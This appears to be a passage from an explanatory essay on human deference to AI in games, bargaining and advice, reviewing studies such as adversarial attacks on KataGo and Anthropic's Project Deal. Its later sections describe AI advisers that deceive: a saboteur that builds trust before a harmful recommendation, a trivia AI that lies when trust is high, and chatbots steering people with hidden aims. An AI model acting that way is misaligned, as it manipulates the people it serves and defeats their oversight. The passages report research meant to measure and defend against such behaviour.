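In the fourth game Lee showed that a person can respect a program and still test it. He had already lost the match, 3–0, when he played a surprising move, the 78th of the game. AlphaGo responded badly, and Lee won. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said afterwards that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when its estimate of its chances was still about 70 per cent, and that the estimate fell only around move 87. If Lee had taken AlphaGo's continued steady play as proof that his idea had failed, he might have given up his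 advantage.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

AlphaGo's mistake came in one complicated game, but researchers later found an error that people could provoke repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any person. Their program was not good at Go in general, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading KataGo into one kind of blunder.

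In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe, and still estimates that it will almost certainly win. By the time its estimate falls sharply, it can no longer save the stones, and it usually loses the game because the group is so large.

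People can carry out this attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a leading program based on KataGo, as the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023. A competent amateur who looks at the ring can count the empty points around it and see that they are running out. But strong Go programs had been in wide use for years before people learned of this weakness, and they learned of it only after another program found it.

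KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers, and building a Go program on a different kind of neural network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91 per cent of games against the first, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the same trick.

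KataGo still evaluates ordinary positions far better than an amateur. But an amateur who sees a ring of stones under attack should count the empty points herself, even if KataGo's score makes the outcome seem certain.

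## How people respond to offers made by machines

Someone who receives an offer can refuse it, ask for more or deal with somebody else, whereas a chess player has to answer whatever move the opponent makes. Programs now make some offers. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, mention Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate with suppliers, and Nibble, a bot that haggles with customers of the clothes retailer ASOS.

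Suppose the woman selling her van values it at £5,500 and accepts the dealer's first offer of £6,200, although the dealer's program was allowed to pay £7,000. She may have deferred to the program's knowledge of the market, minded unfairness less from a machine than from a person, or never found out that the program could have paid £800 more.

The information that would change her reply depends on her reason for it. If she relied on the program's knowledge, evidence that it often misprices vans would matter. If the offer only annoyed her less because it came from a machine, it might matter more to learn that a person had chosen the price. If she did not see the loss, she would need to find out what the dealer was willing to pay. Most experiments vary only one of these things, so each can test only one of the reasons.

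### Belief that the program knows the price

The most direct evidence that people defer to a program's offers comes from *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024), which reports five studies of negotiations between businesses and consumers, between businesses, and between consumers. People adjusted the price less in their counteroffers when an algorithm had made the offer than when a person had. They credited the algorithm with precise decisions and thorough knowledge of the market. This confidence had a larger effect on people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, and casting doubt on AI's infallibility reduced the effect.

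That last result points to deference, because someone who simply minds unfairness less when it comes from a machine has no reason to bargain harder on hearing that machines make mistakes. However, these were scenario experiments, in which people responded to a described negotiation. Someone selling their own van might take more care over their reply.

Believing that a buying program can estimate market prices accurately is not in itself a good reason for a seller to ask it for less. The program may have an excellent estimate of a van's value, but the seller sees only its offer. If such programs usually open £800 below their limit, an offer of £6,200 suggests a limit of about £7,000. A program with better market data might have a more sensible limit, but opening below that limit would still make sense.

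A modest counteroffer can still be the right choice. Suppose the program would certainly accept £6,500, leaving the seller £1,000 better off than if she kept the van, and might accept £7,000, leaving her £1,500 better off. If a refusal would end the negotiation, she should ask for £7,000 only if she thinks the program has more than a two-thirds chance of accepting. If she could still take the £6,200 after a refusal, a chance above 37.5 per cent would be enough. Shen and Jin's result therefore shows that people gave weight to the algorithm's supposed knowledge, but it does not show how much money they would have lost by doing so.

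People can think a program is well informed without trusting it. Fu and colleagues describe a study of imagined job negotiations in which people expected to trust an AI counterpart less than a human one, even when the AI had an avatar. A job applicant might think that a program has accurate information about the going salary and also expect that information to be used against her.

### When AI suppliers got higher prices

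In some negotiations, AI systems have won better terms from people, though it is unclear whether deference was the reason. According to Fu and colleagues, Chen and Huang (2026) had people act as retailers and bargain with AI suppliers over a wholesale price and a quantity. In most versions of the experiment, the results were similar to those between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

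Unsold stock makes a contract harder to evaluate. Suppose a retailer sells an item for 60 and has an equal chance of finding 60 or 100 customers. If she buys 100 items at 50 each, she makes 10 on every item she sells, but she spends 5,000 and takes in an average of 4,800, so she loses 200 on average. If she buys 60 items at the same price, she is sure to make 600. A retailer who looked only at the profit on each sale might accept the larger contract.

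The retailers may therefore have miscalculated, as most buyers did in Samuelson and Bazerman's company problem, without assuming that the supplier knew better. The AI suppliers may also have held out longer. To test for deference, researchers could show two groups the same sequence of offers and tell only one group that an AI made them.

### The ultimatum game

Economists often study reactions to unfairness with the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total. Proposers typically offer around 40 per cent.

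The ultimatum game is useful here because responders know exactly what they will get if they accept an offer and that they will get nothing if they refuse. A responder who accepts a poor offer from a machine therefore cannot be deferring to its knowledge of the right price, because the game has no right price.

Early evidence suggested that people resent unfairness less when it comes from a machine. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which people rejected unequal offers more often from a human partner than from a computer. They still rejected many of the computer's offers, even though no other person would have received the larger share.

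A much larger recent experiment also found that people were more likely to accept a low offer if they thought it came from a machine. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports that 626 people played a single round online and were offered 10 cents out of a dollar. The researchers fixed the offer in advance, but told some participants that it came from another person and others that it came from a recently developed AI. Of those who thought the offer came from an AI, 49.2 per cent accepted, compared with 37.5 per cent of those who thought it came from a person.

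The researchers think acceptance differed because people see AI as rational and respond by being more rational themselves. In an earlier survey, 100 people rated how decisions are made on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason), giving AI an average of 8.35 and a typical person 4.33. In the ultimatum game, participants' beliefs about how the proposer made decisions statistically accounted for the difference in acceptance.

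But participants reported those beliefs only after replying to the offer, so some may have chosen a belief that fitted their reply. People may also expect less fairness from an AI or hold it less responsible, as *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* acknowledges. The belief may also be changing. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studied what people consider appropriate in similar games and concluded that its results were consistent with people seeing machines' offers as partly emotional.

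The people who accepted the 10 cents did not lose by it, since they would otherwise have received nothing. The owner of an AI would not necessarily profit from making such offers. If 49.2 per cent of people accept, an AI that keeps 90 cents earns about 44 cents a game on average. An even split would earn it 50 cents if people always accepted. The 10-cent offer would earn more than that only if more than about 56 per cent of people accepted it (0.50 / 0.90).

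### Bargaining over several stages

In most real negotiations, a refusal leads to another offer. Fu and colleagues studied this with 78 students in Osaka, who played ten rounds of a game in which two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer. The second player could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first player could reject that and make a final offer. With each new stage, the first player's points fell to 60 per cent of their previous value and the second player's to 40 per cent.

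If both players cared only about points, the first player would open by offering 16. At the final stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, worth 36 by then (100 × 0.6²). To avoid that stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points at the second stage, also worth 36 to the first player (60 × 0.6). The second player would keep 40 points, worth 16 (40 × 0.4), and should therefore accept 16 at the start.

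Hardly anyone opened with so low an offer. A third of the students bargained with each other, and the rest bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one of the two AI groups, the AI's points were worth nothing to anybody. In the other, the points that an AI earned could determine the pay of a participant. The researchers counted any offer below 50 as unfair:

| Other party | Average opening offer people made | Unfair opening offers people accepted |
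|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI whose points benefit nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI whose points may benefit a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People were less generous to the AI than to each other, but they accepted unfair offers at almost the same rate from a person as from an AI with no beneficiary. These offers were only mildly unfair. The AI's first offer was 40 points in 253 of 260 cases, while a purely selfish player would offer 16.

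Some people were still willing to lose money to reject a machine's offer. A student who turned down 40 points could get at most 40 at the next stage, and only if the AI agreed to take nothing. Students rejected 18 opening offers from the AI with no beneficiary, and each time they made a counteroffer that would have given them less than the offer they had rejected. When students rejected another student's offer, they did this in 11 of 15 cases.

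Students who had bargained with an AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who had bargained with a person, and were less likely to say that they had retaliated against unfair offers. They were also more likely to accept an unfair offer in the last five rounds, though not in the first five. Fu and colleagues suggest that with experience, people came to see a person's unfair offer as deliberate and an AI's as less blameworthy, but each group had only 26 students.

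The possibility that a person would benefit had a clearer effect on whether students accepted. An AI that keeps 60 points averages about 52 points a round from immediate agreements if people accept 86 per cent of its offers, and about 59 if they accept 97.6 per cent. A company could therefore gain by reminding people that its program works on someone's behalf. However, the beneficiary in this experiment was another participant, and the van seller might feel less sympathy for a dealer.

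The students also did well against the AI. Those who moved first earned an average of 56.3 points against the AI with no beneficiary, compared with 51.4 against another student. The researchers told GPT-5.4 only the rules and gave it no bargaining strategy, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would fare against a system built to exploit them.

### Results that point the other way

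Other experiments found that people were no more tolerant of machines than of humans, and sometimes less. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues tested an algorithm that imitated people, one designed to maximise its gains and one that came with no explanation. People generally treated all three much as they treated a human opponent. As in Osaka, people were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

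In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) had participants play 21 rounds of the ultimatum game. Participants rejected offers that put them at a disadvantage more often, and felt worse after receiving them, when the offers came from an AI rather than a person. But they were more likely to reject offers of more than a fair share when those came from a person, perhaps because they felt less guilty about taking money from a machine.

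The number of rounds may explain part of the conflict with the 10-cent experiment. Someone who plays only once gains nothing by refusing, but someone who expects 20 more offers may refuse in the hope of better ones. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* cites research in which people used repeated games to try to train an AI to be fair. The number of rounds would not explain why people felt worse after an AI's offer, or why the students in Osaka, who also played repeatedly, reported less anger.

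People may also avoid machines if they have a choice. In *For What It's Worth*, a study with 480 participants, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let responders choose whether to bargain with a person, a person with an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI acting for a person who took no part. Most responders chose a human opponent, and they demanded more money to reach an agreement with the autonomous AI.

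The researchers also paid participants to predict how each kind of opponent would behave. Most people whose predictions favoured the human proposer chose the human. But most of those who expected to earn more from the autonomous AI still avoided it, so an expectation of worse offers does not explain their choice.

People paid to avoid a party they expected to treat them better, which is almost the reverse of deference. This also complicates the finding that people accept more when a machine's earnings go to a person, since the autonomous AI was acting for a person. Participants may have disliked that this person had left the decision to a machine. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now use chatbots every day might choose differently.

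### Blame and unequal outcomes

People can reject an unfair offer to punish whoever made it or because they dislike ending up with less. Labeling the offer as an AI's should weaken the first motive more than the second. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments, with 2,425 people in total, in which participants blamed an AI less than a person for dividing money unfairly. They were then less willing to pay to punish an unfair person in a later, unrelated decision.

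*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2025) provides evidence on the second motive. It estimates how much money people would give up to reduce the payoff of a partner who is ahead of them, and finds no difference between human and machine partners. Both estimates are close to zero. With a human partner, people would give up only about 6 pence to reduce the partner's payoff by a pound.

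If people blame machines less, that would explain the 10-cent result, and a remaining dislike of unequal shares could explain why half the participants still rejected the AI's offer. But people who blame machines less should also reject fewer of their offers, and over 21 rounds participants rejected more of the AI's offers. Together, the ultimatum experiments do not support a general claim that people accept unfair treatment from machines.

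### Losses that people do not notice

People who never learn that they could have got a better deal have nothing to be angry about. Researchers can seldom study this kind of loss, because they need to know how the same negotiation would have gone otherwise. Anthropic came close in Project Deal, which compared two of its models as bargainers, by running the same market four times.

Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. Separate AI agents then advertised the goods on the company's messaging system, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

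The same employees took part in all four markets. In two of the markets, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know that the models differed.

The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, fetched $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across all the markets, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on a median price of $12. People whose agent was Opus also completed about two more deals. The agents chose whom to trade with, so some of the price difference may have come from finding keener buyers and cheaper sellers rather than from better haggling.

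The loss per person was modest. In the market that counted, employees made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. At that rate, someone with the weaker model would have sold about $58 worth of goods, bought the same amount, and been about $14 worse off on prices. That is a large share of the money that changed hands, but it is easy to miss when spread over five or six deals for second-hand goods.

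Afterwards the employees rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. These averages could hide some perceived unfairness. If 1 meant unfair to the seller, for example, a stronger agent that bought for too little and sold for too much would receive low ratings when it bought and high ratings when it sold, and these would average out near the middle.

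The employees also ranked their overall results in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion, because 28 people are too few to reliably detect a moderate preference. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Even if 61 per cent of all such people preferred it, as in this sample, a sample of 28 would reach that threshold only about one time in six.

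The employees also had more information than most people would. The survey showed them their results from all four markets, so someone could see that a bicycle had sold for much more in one than in another. In an ordinary sale, the owner would see only one price. But a higher total price does not always mean a better result. A person might reasonably prefer paying $3 too much for a lamp she loved to getting a bargain on one she didn't need.

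In Project Deal, the AI agents accepted all the offers themselves, so the project cannot show whether people defer to offers made by machines. Its participants were volunteers from an AI company, who may have been unusually willing to let AI act for them. They traded with colleagues for modest sums, using money they had been given. People selling a car or a house would probably check the price more carefully.

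### When unequal agents bargain with each other

Stronger models also do better in simulated markets, and the results suggest that it matters whether the buyer or the seller has the stronger one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models negotiate over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its owner's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Each pair could negotiate for up to 30 rounds.

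OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, and its much older GPT-3.5 was the weakest. The average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between different buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by 14.9 points between different sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Project Deal, by contrast, a stronger model helped buyers and sellers almost equally. Only the sellers in the simulation knew the wholesale cost, and stronger models may have made better use of that information.

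An agent that bargains hard on each sale may earn less in total because it closes fewer sales. In the simulation, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per completed sale but closed few sales. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per sale with the number of sales and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5, which closed many sales at thin margins. An owner who saw only the completed sales could easily misjudge both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5.

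Some agents made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Buyers' agents sometimes exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and sellers' agents sometimes sold below cost. An owner could prevent these mistakes with ordinary software that rejects any deal outside set limits. Buyers' agents also settled too early when they had plenty to spend, although they were told to get the lowest possible price. With smaller budgets, they got significantly larger discounts on the same products.

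This last mistake would be particularly hard for the owner to detect. Suppose a man tells his agent that his budget is £12,000 for a car that retails at £10,000, and the agent buys it for £9,700. He appears to have saved £300 on the retail price and £2,300 on his budget. He will not find out that the agent might have paid £9,200 if he had given it a budget of £9,500.

The owner's instructions to an AI agent can matter as much as the choice of model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had AI agents bargain over wholesale contracts for up to ten rounds. Changing which company's model acted as the seller shifted the division of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. But the strongest influence was how patient an agent was told to be, which accounted for 90 per cent of the variation the researchers could explain. A company that needs a quick sale can instruct its agent to bargain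 as if it had plenty of time.

In Project Deal, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of a sale or on the price. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. An instruction to be tough may have little effect if it does not change what the agent asks for or how long it will wait.

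AI agents' willingness to accept an offer is a poor guide to whether people would accept it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and groups of AI agents played the same games. In one version, the people achieved 59 per cent of the possible gains and the best AI agents 62 per cent. The agents made cautious, generous offers that other agents usually accepted, while people made offers closer to an even split, which other people rejected more often. People and agents never played each other, so the experiment does not show how people would have replied to the agents' offers.

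## How a capable adviser could exploit deference

The woman selling her van knows that the dealer's program works for the dealer, but people who consult an adviser usually assume that it works for them. If they are wrong, the adviser can exploit their deference by giving good advice until a decision that matters, then recommending something harmful that they cannot distinguish from its usual advice.

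This takes considerable skill, because the adviser has to recognise the decisive moment and find an option that is bad for the person but looks sound to them. Leela's success in odds chess shows that a program can learn which positions people handle badly, and a hostile adviser could use similar knowledge to decide when to offer such an option.

### Why a good record proves so little

Suppose the club player thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her adviser is hostile, so the odds that it is honest are 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each recommendation should change those odds as follows:

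new odds of honesty = old odds × (chance that an honest adviser would recommend this) / (chance that a hostile adviser would recommend this)

The fraction is called the *likelihood ratio*. If a hostile adviser behaves exactly like an honest one until the decisive move, the ratio is 1 for every earlier move, so after 40 excellent moves the odds that the adviser is honest are still 9 to 1. The moves are good evidence of the adviser's skill at chess but not of its intentions. She should therefore allow for a 10 per cent chance of sabotage at the decisive moment, which nearly triples her chance of getting a bad move there.

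A saboteur that does not wait to give bad advice is easier to expose. If an honest adviser recommends a good move 95 per cent of the time and a hostile one 80 per cent, 20 good moves in a row multiply the odds that the adviser is honest by about 31 (0.95/0.80, raised to the power of 20), from 9 to 1 to about 280 to 1.

An adviser's record is informative, even if the adviser may be a patient saboteur, when it includes occasions on which sabotage would have helped a hostile adviser. If the odds that an adviser is honest start at 9 to 1, and an honest adviser was twice as likely as a hostile one to give good advice at an earlier turning point, then good advice there raises the odds to 18 to 1. The chance of hostility falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. Someone who has only asked an adviser where to eat has learned little about whether to trust it with the sale of a house.

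Waiting also works against the saboteur, because the good advice it gives in the meantime helps the person. Someone whose adviser makes them £1,000 a year for ten years and then cheats them out of £5,000 is still better off than if they had ignored its advice.

### How much a few moves can change

Sabotage at a few chosen moments is worthwhile only if those moments decide a lot. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, measured how much a player gains from taking a few moves from a strong engine. Two equally strong, weakened versions of Stockfish played each other, while Stockfish at full strength watched and replaced a limited number of White's moves. White's average score rose quickly when the helper chose its moments well:

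| Moves replaced | Moments chosen at random | Moments chosen well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

A score of 0.91 corresponds to a 400-point rating advantage. In a simple version of the method, the helper stepped in only when its move would raise White's expected score by more than a set amount, about 0.2 if it could step in only once. One move chosen this way helped more than five chosen at random.

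Keren expects people to gain less than programs do, because people more often fail to win from winning positions, and suggests subtracting about 0.08 from the scores.

Keren measured help, so the claim that a few bad moves could do similar harm is an inference. They might do more harm, because a good move helps only where the player would have made a mistake, while a bad move can hurt in almost any position. But a saboteur has to find bad moves that the player will accept, and a weak opponent may fail to punish them. The simulated White also played every move the helper chose, which a person might not do.

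### Chess advisers who may be hostile

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed using chess to study how people should treat an adviser they cannot trust. Researchers would train two kinds of advisers, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose, both far stronger than the player. The player would know the chance of getting each kind but not which one was advising. Hostile advisers would be common enough that ignoring all the advice would work better than following all of it. The experiment would test whether the player could do better still by following some of it.

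Programs would fill all the roles at first, because training requires millions of games, and people could take over as players later. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed. Researchers could then find the minimum chance of honesty that makes an adviser worth listening to. Miller and colleagues would worry more if players ignored every adviser with less than a 40 per cent chance of being honest than if they ignored only those below 20 per cent.

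A hostile adviser trying to make a player lose would probably face several difficulties. Obvious blunders would give it away, so it would have to recommend moves that look good but fail several moves later. If the player notices the problem in time, or her opponent doesn't exploit it, the adviser may reveal itself without doing any damage. Its good advice may also put the player in such a strong position that she can win without further help.

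The best move sometimes looks bizarre to the player. A hostile adviser can make any argument that an honest one can, so the player can't tell them apart by their arguments. Even an honest adviser may therefore have to recommend moves that are strong and also look strong to the player.

Following an adviser who is probably hostile can even be sensible. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of several doors. With ten doors, a guess is right 10 per cent of the time, so a person who can only guess should follow an adviser who knows where the prize is and has a 20 per cent chance of being honest. Similarly, a player in a hopeless position has little to lose by following such an adviser.

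### Two games of Deception Chess

Volunteers tried a similar experiment, called Deception Chess, with human advisers. In each of two games, a player faced a chess program while advised by three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose.

The player in the first game was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers 1500 to 1600. The organiser, who was also the honest adviser, estimated the program's rating at 1200 to 1300. The player won, despite being 70 per cent confident at the end that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

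To gain trust, the liars recommended mostly good moves for the first half of the game. One of them then persuaded the player to make a bad pawn move, and hardly anyone objected. The program later made several mistakes, which let the player recover.

Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a pawn sacrifice to reach a simpler position that the adviser considered winning. The sacrifice looked suspicious to everyone else, and the player chose another move. Earlier, the player had rejected a queen move from the honest adviser after a liar warned that it might be a trap. That time, the liar's alternative move was better, according to a chess engine.

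The player in the second game was new to chess and lost. The advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and the program was nominally rated 1400 there. The honest adviser strongly recommended exchanging queens, but the player followed the liars instead. Later, with time running short, a liar suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but the player took the rook immediately and lost his queen.

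Afterwards, the losing player was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was a liar. He had not realised that there were two liars, but once he learned this, he identified the other with 90 per cent confidence. The player who won had trusted a liar.

Two games are very weak evidence of how well people can resist bad advice. The players differed greatly in skill, the second player misunderstood chess notation and was short of time, and the advisers were much weaker than an engine. But the second game suggests why a wide gap in skill could favour liars. The advisers could explain little beyond the next move or two, so they argued mainly from general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify good moves.

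### Gaining influence and using it

An adviser whom people ignore may be able to win their trust by disagreeing with the one they follow. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021), people chose one of two programmed advisers to bet for them on one of two colours in each of 20 rounds. They also saw what the other adviser recommended. Both advisers had the same evidence about which colour would win. One always reported it honestly. The other was honest when chosen, but recommended the less likely colour when people ignored it and the evidence was weak.

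This can work because people compare advisers by their results. Kurvers and colleagues modelled a client who gives each adviser a weight and updates it after every round:

new weight of adviser 1 = w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

Here *w* is an adviser's current weight and *c* is the probability it gave to the colour that won. Suppose the chosen adviser has a weight of 0.8 and gives white a 4/9 chance, while the ignored one has a weight of 0.2 and says white is certain to win. If white wins, the ignored adviser's weight rises to 0.56 and the client switches to it. If black wins, the ignored adviser's weight falls to zero, but the client was already ignoring it.

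In seven studies with 802 people in total, participants tended to choose the strategic adviser more often as the rounds went on, although it was no more accurate than the honest one. The trend was statistically significant in all but one study. Pairs of people who discussed their choices also came to prefer the strategic adviser. Choosing it did them no harm, because it was honest once chosen, but a hostile adviser could use the same method to gain trust before an important decision.

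In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI assistant helps people at first and then works against them. Each of 25 three-student teams answered 25 trivia questions. Team members answered individually, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and divided points between themselves and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to those who were right. After every round, the students learned the correct answer.

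For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. After that, it decided when to give a wrong answer using predictions of how the team's trust would change. When it gave a wrong answer and the team's most accurate player was also wrong, it copied that player's answer.

Scores fell under both versions of the attack. The fall was statistically significant when the AI predicted the team's trust with a neural network trained on human data, but not when it used a psychological model. Teams learned to distrust the AI, but only after it had done significant harm.

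No team played all 25 rounds with an honest AI, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the fall, but they would not easily explain why one version did significantly more damage than the other. The students also got immediate feedback, which people rarely get when they ask for advice about their health or career. *Learning to Lie* looked at when to give bad answers, and *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) also uses a timing-based attack to argue that tests of AI-assisted decisions should account for how people behave.

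Programs can also influence people's choices without advising them. Dezfouli and colleagues (2020) used neural-network models of human choice to create opponents that pushed people towards particular patterns of behaviour. The method worked in three tasks: choosing between options, holding back a response and making a social decision. These opponents could steer people who didn't think the opponents knew better, so successful manipulation does not prove deference.

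### Chatbots with hidden aims

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards particular products. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an ebook to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to promote. They also asked participants whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, of which books:

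| How the books were promoted | Chose a promoted book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

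The last column gives the average share of the books participants named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed nothing count as zero. Even with a warning and labels, more than half the participants chose a promoted book. Hiding the chatbot's aim made its promotion harder to detect but also less persuasive, perhaps because the chatbot could not push as hard.

There was little sign that people ended up with books they valued less. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. When they learned which books had been promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. But the promoted books were chosen at random, and a real shop might do more harm by promoting whatever earned it the most.

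Hidden aims can also affect more personal decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025) compared a neutral chatbot with two that had hidden objectives, in a trial where 233 people faced financial and emotional decisions. People were significantly susceptible to the manipulation. A chatbot with only a hidden objective could be as effective as one that also used established psychological tactics, so a person who watches for familiar tactics may still be vulnerable. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how people's beliefs changed in 1,035 conversations where they sought everyday advice from AI models with hidden incentives. Beliefs changed most when the incentives were harmful.

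A much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of them read one-sided information on cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as persuading them to support a policy or choose a riskier investment. In some conversations, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics.

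The model generally influenced people more than the cards did on public policy and investments, but its results on health supplements were mixed. When it wasn't instructed to use manipulative tactics, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Results differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two.

People do not always change their behaviour after talking to an AI. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a study with 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. These participants may have had firmer views about giving away money than Salvi and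 colleagues' participants had about which unfamiliar book to read.

### Hearing from two opposed advisers

Someone who cannot assess an adviser's claim may find it easier to assess an argument between two advisers. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

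Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both methods on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single AI consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

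After the debate, 57.6 per cent of judges were right, but guessing between two answers is right half the time. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 53 were right after the debate, and with so few judges that result is not clearly better than guessing. Some of the improvement may also have come from judges who guessed wrongly at first and guessed correctly the second time. Panels of judges who used weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

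Debate did not reliably help weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant.

A single adviser can be dangerous when it argues against what people already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19, and found that they were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single consultant. When the consultant argued against their initial view, their accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent. Among people with mainstream views, it fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent, so many of them must have given up correct answers.

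A more capable consultant can make people's judgments less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The consultants argued for a wrong answer about half the time, so greater skill made them more convincing but no more often right.

Debate has produced mixed results elsewhere. Carro and colleagues report that it has helped when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, but that short debates without full access to the text did not help. Debate also seems to require debaters who are better than the judge at recognising the right answer. Even then, a judge who cannot follow the decisive argument may have only general principles to go on, as the player did in the second game of Deception Chess.

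### Checking what an adviser stands to gain

Another defence is to calculate who would benefit if a person followed the advice. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, did this for proposals in Diplomacy, in which players promise each other help and often break their word. They used the part of Cicero that estimates how well a player will do after a given set of moves. For each proposal, they calculated three quantities:

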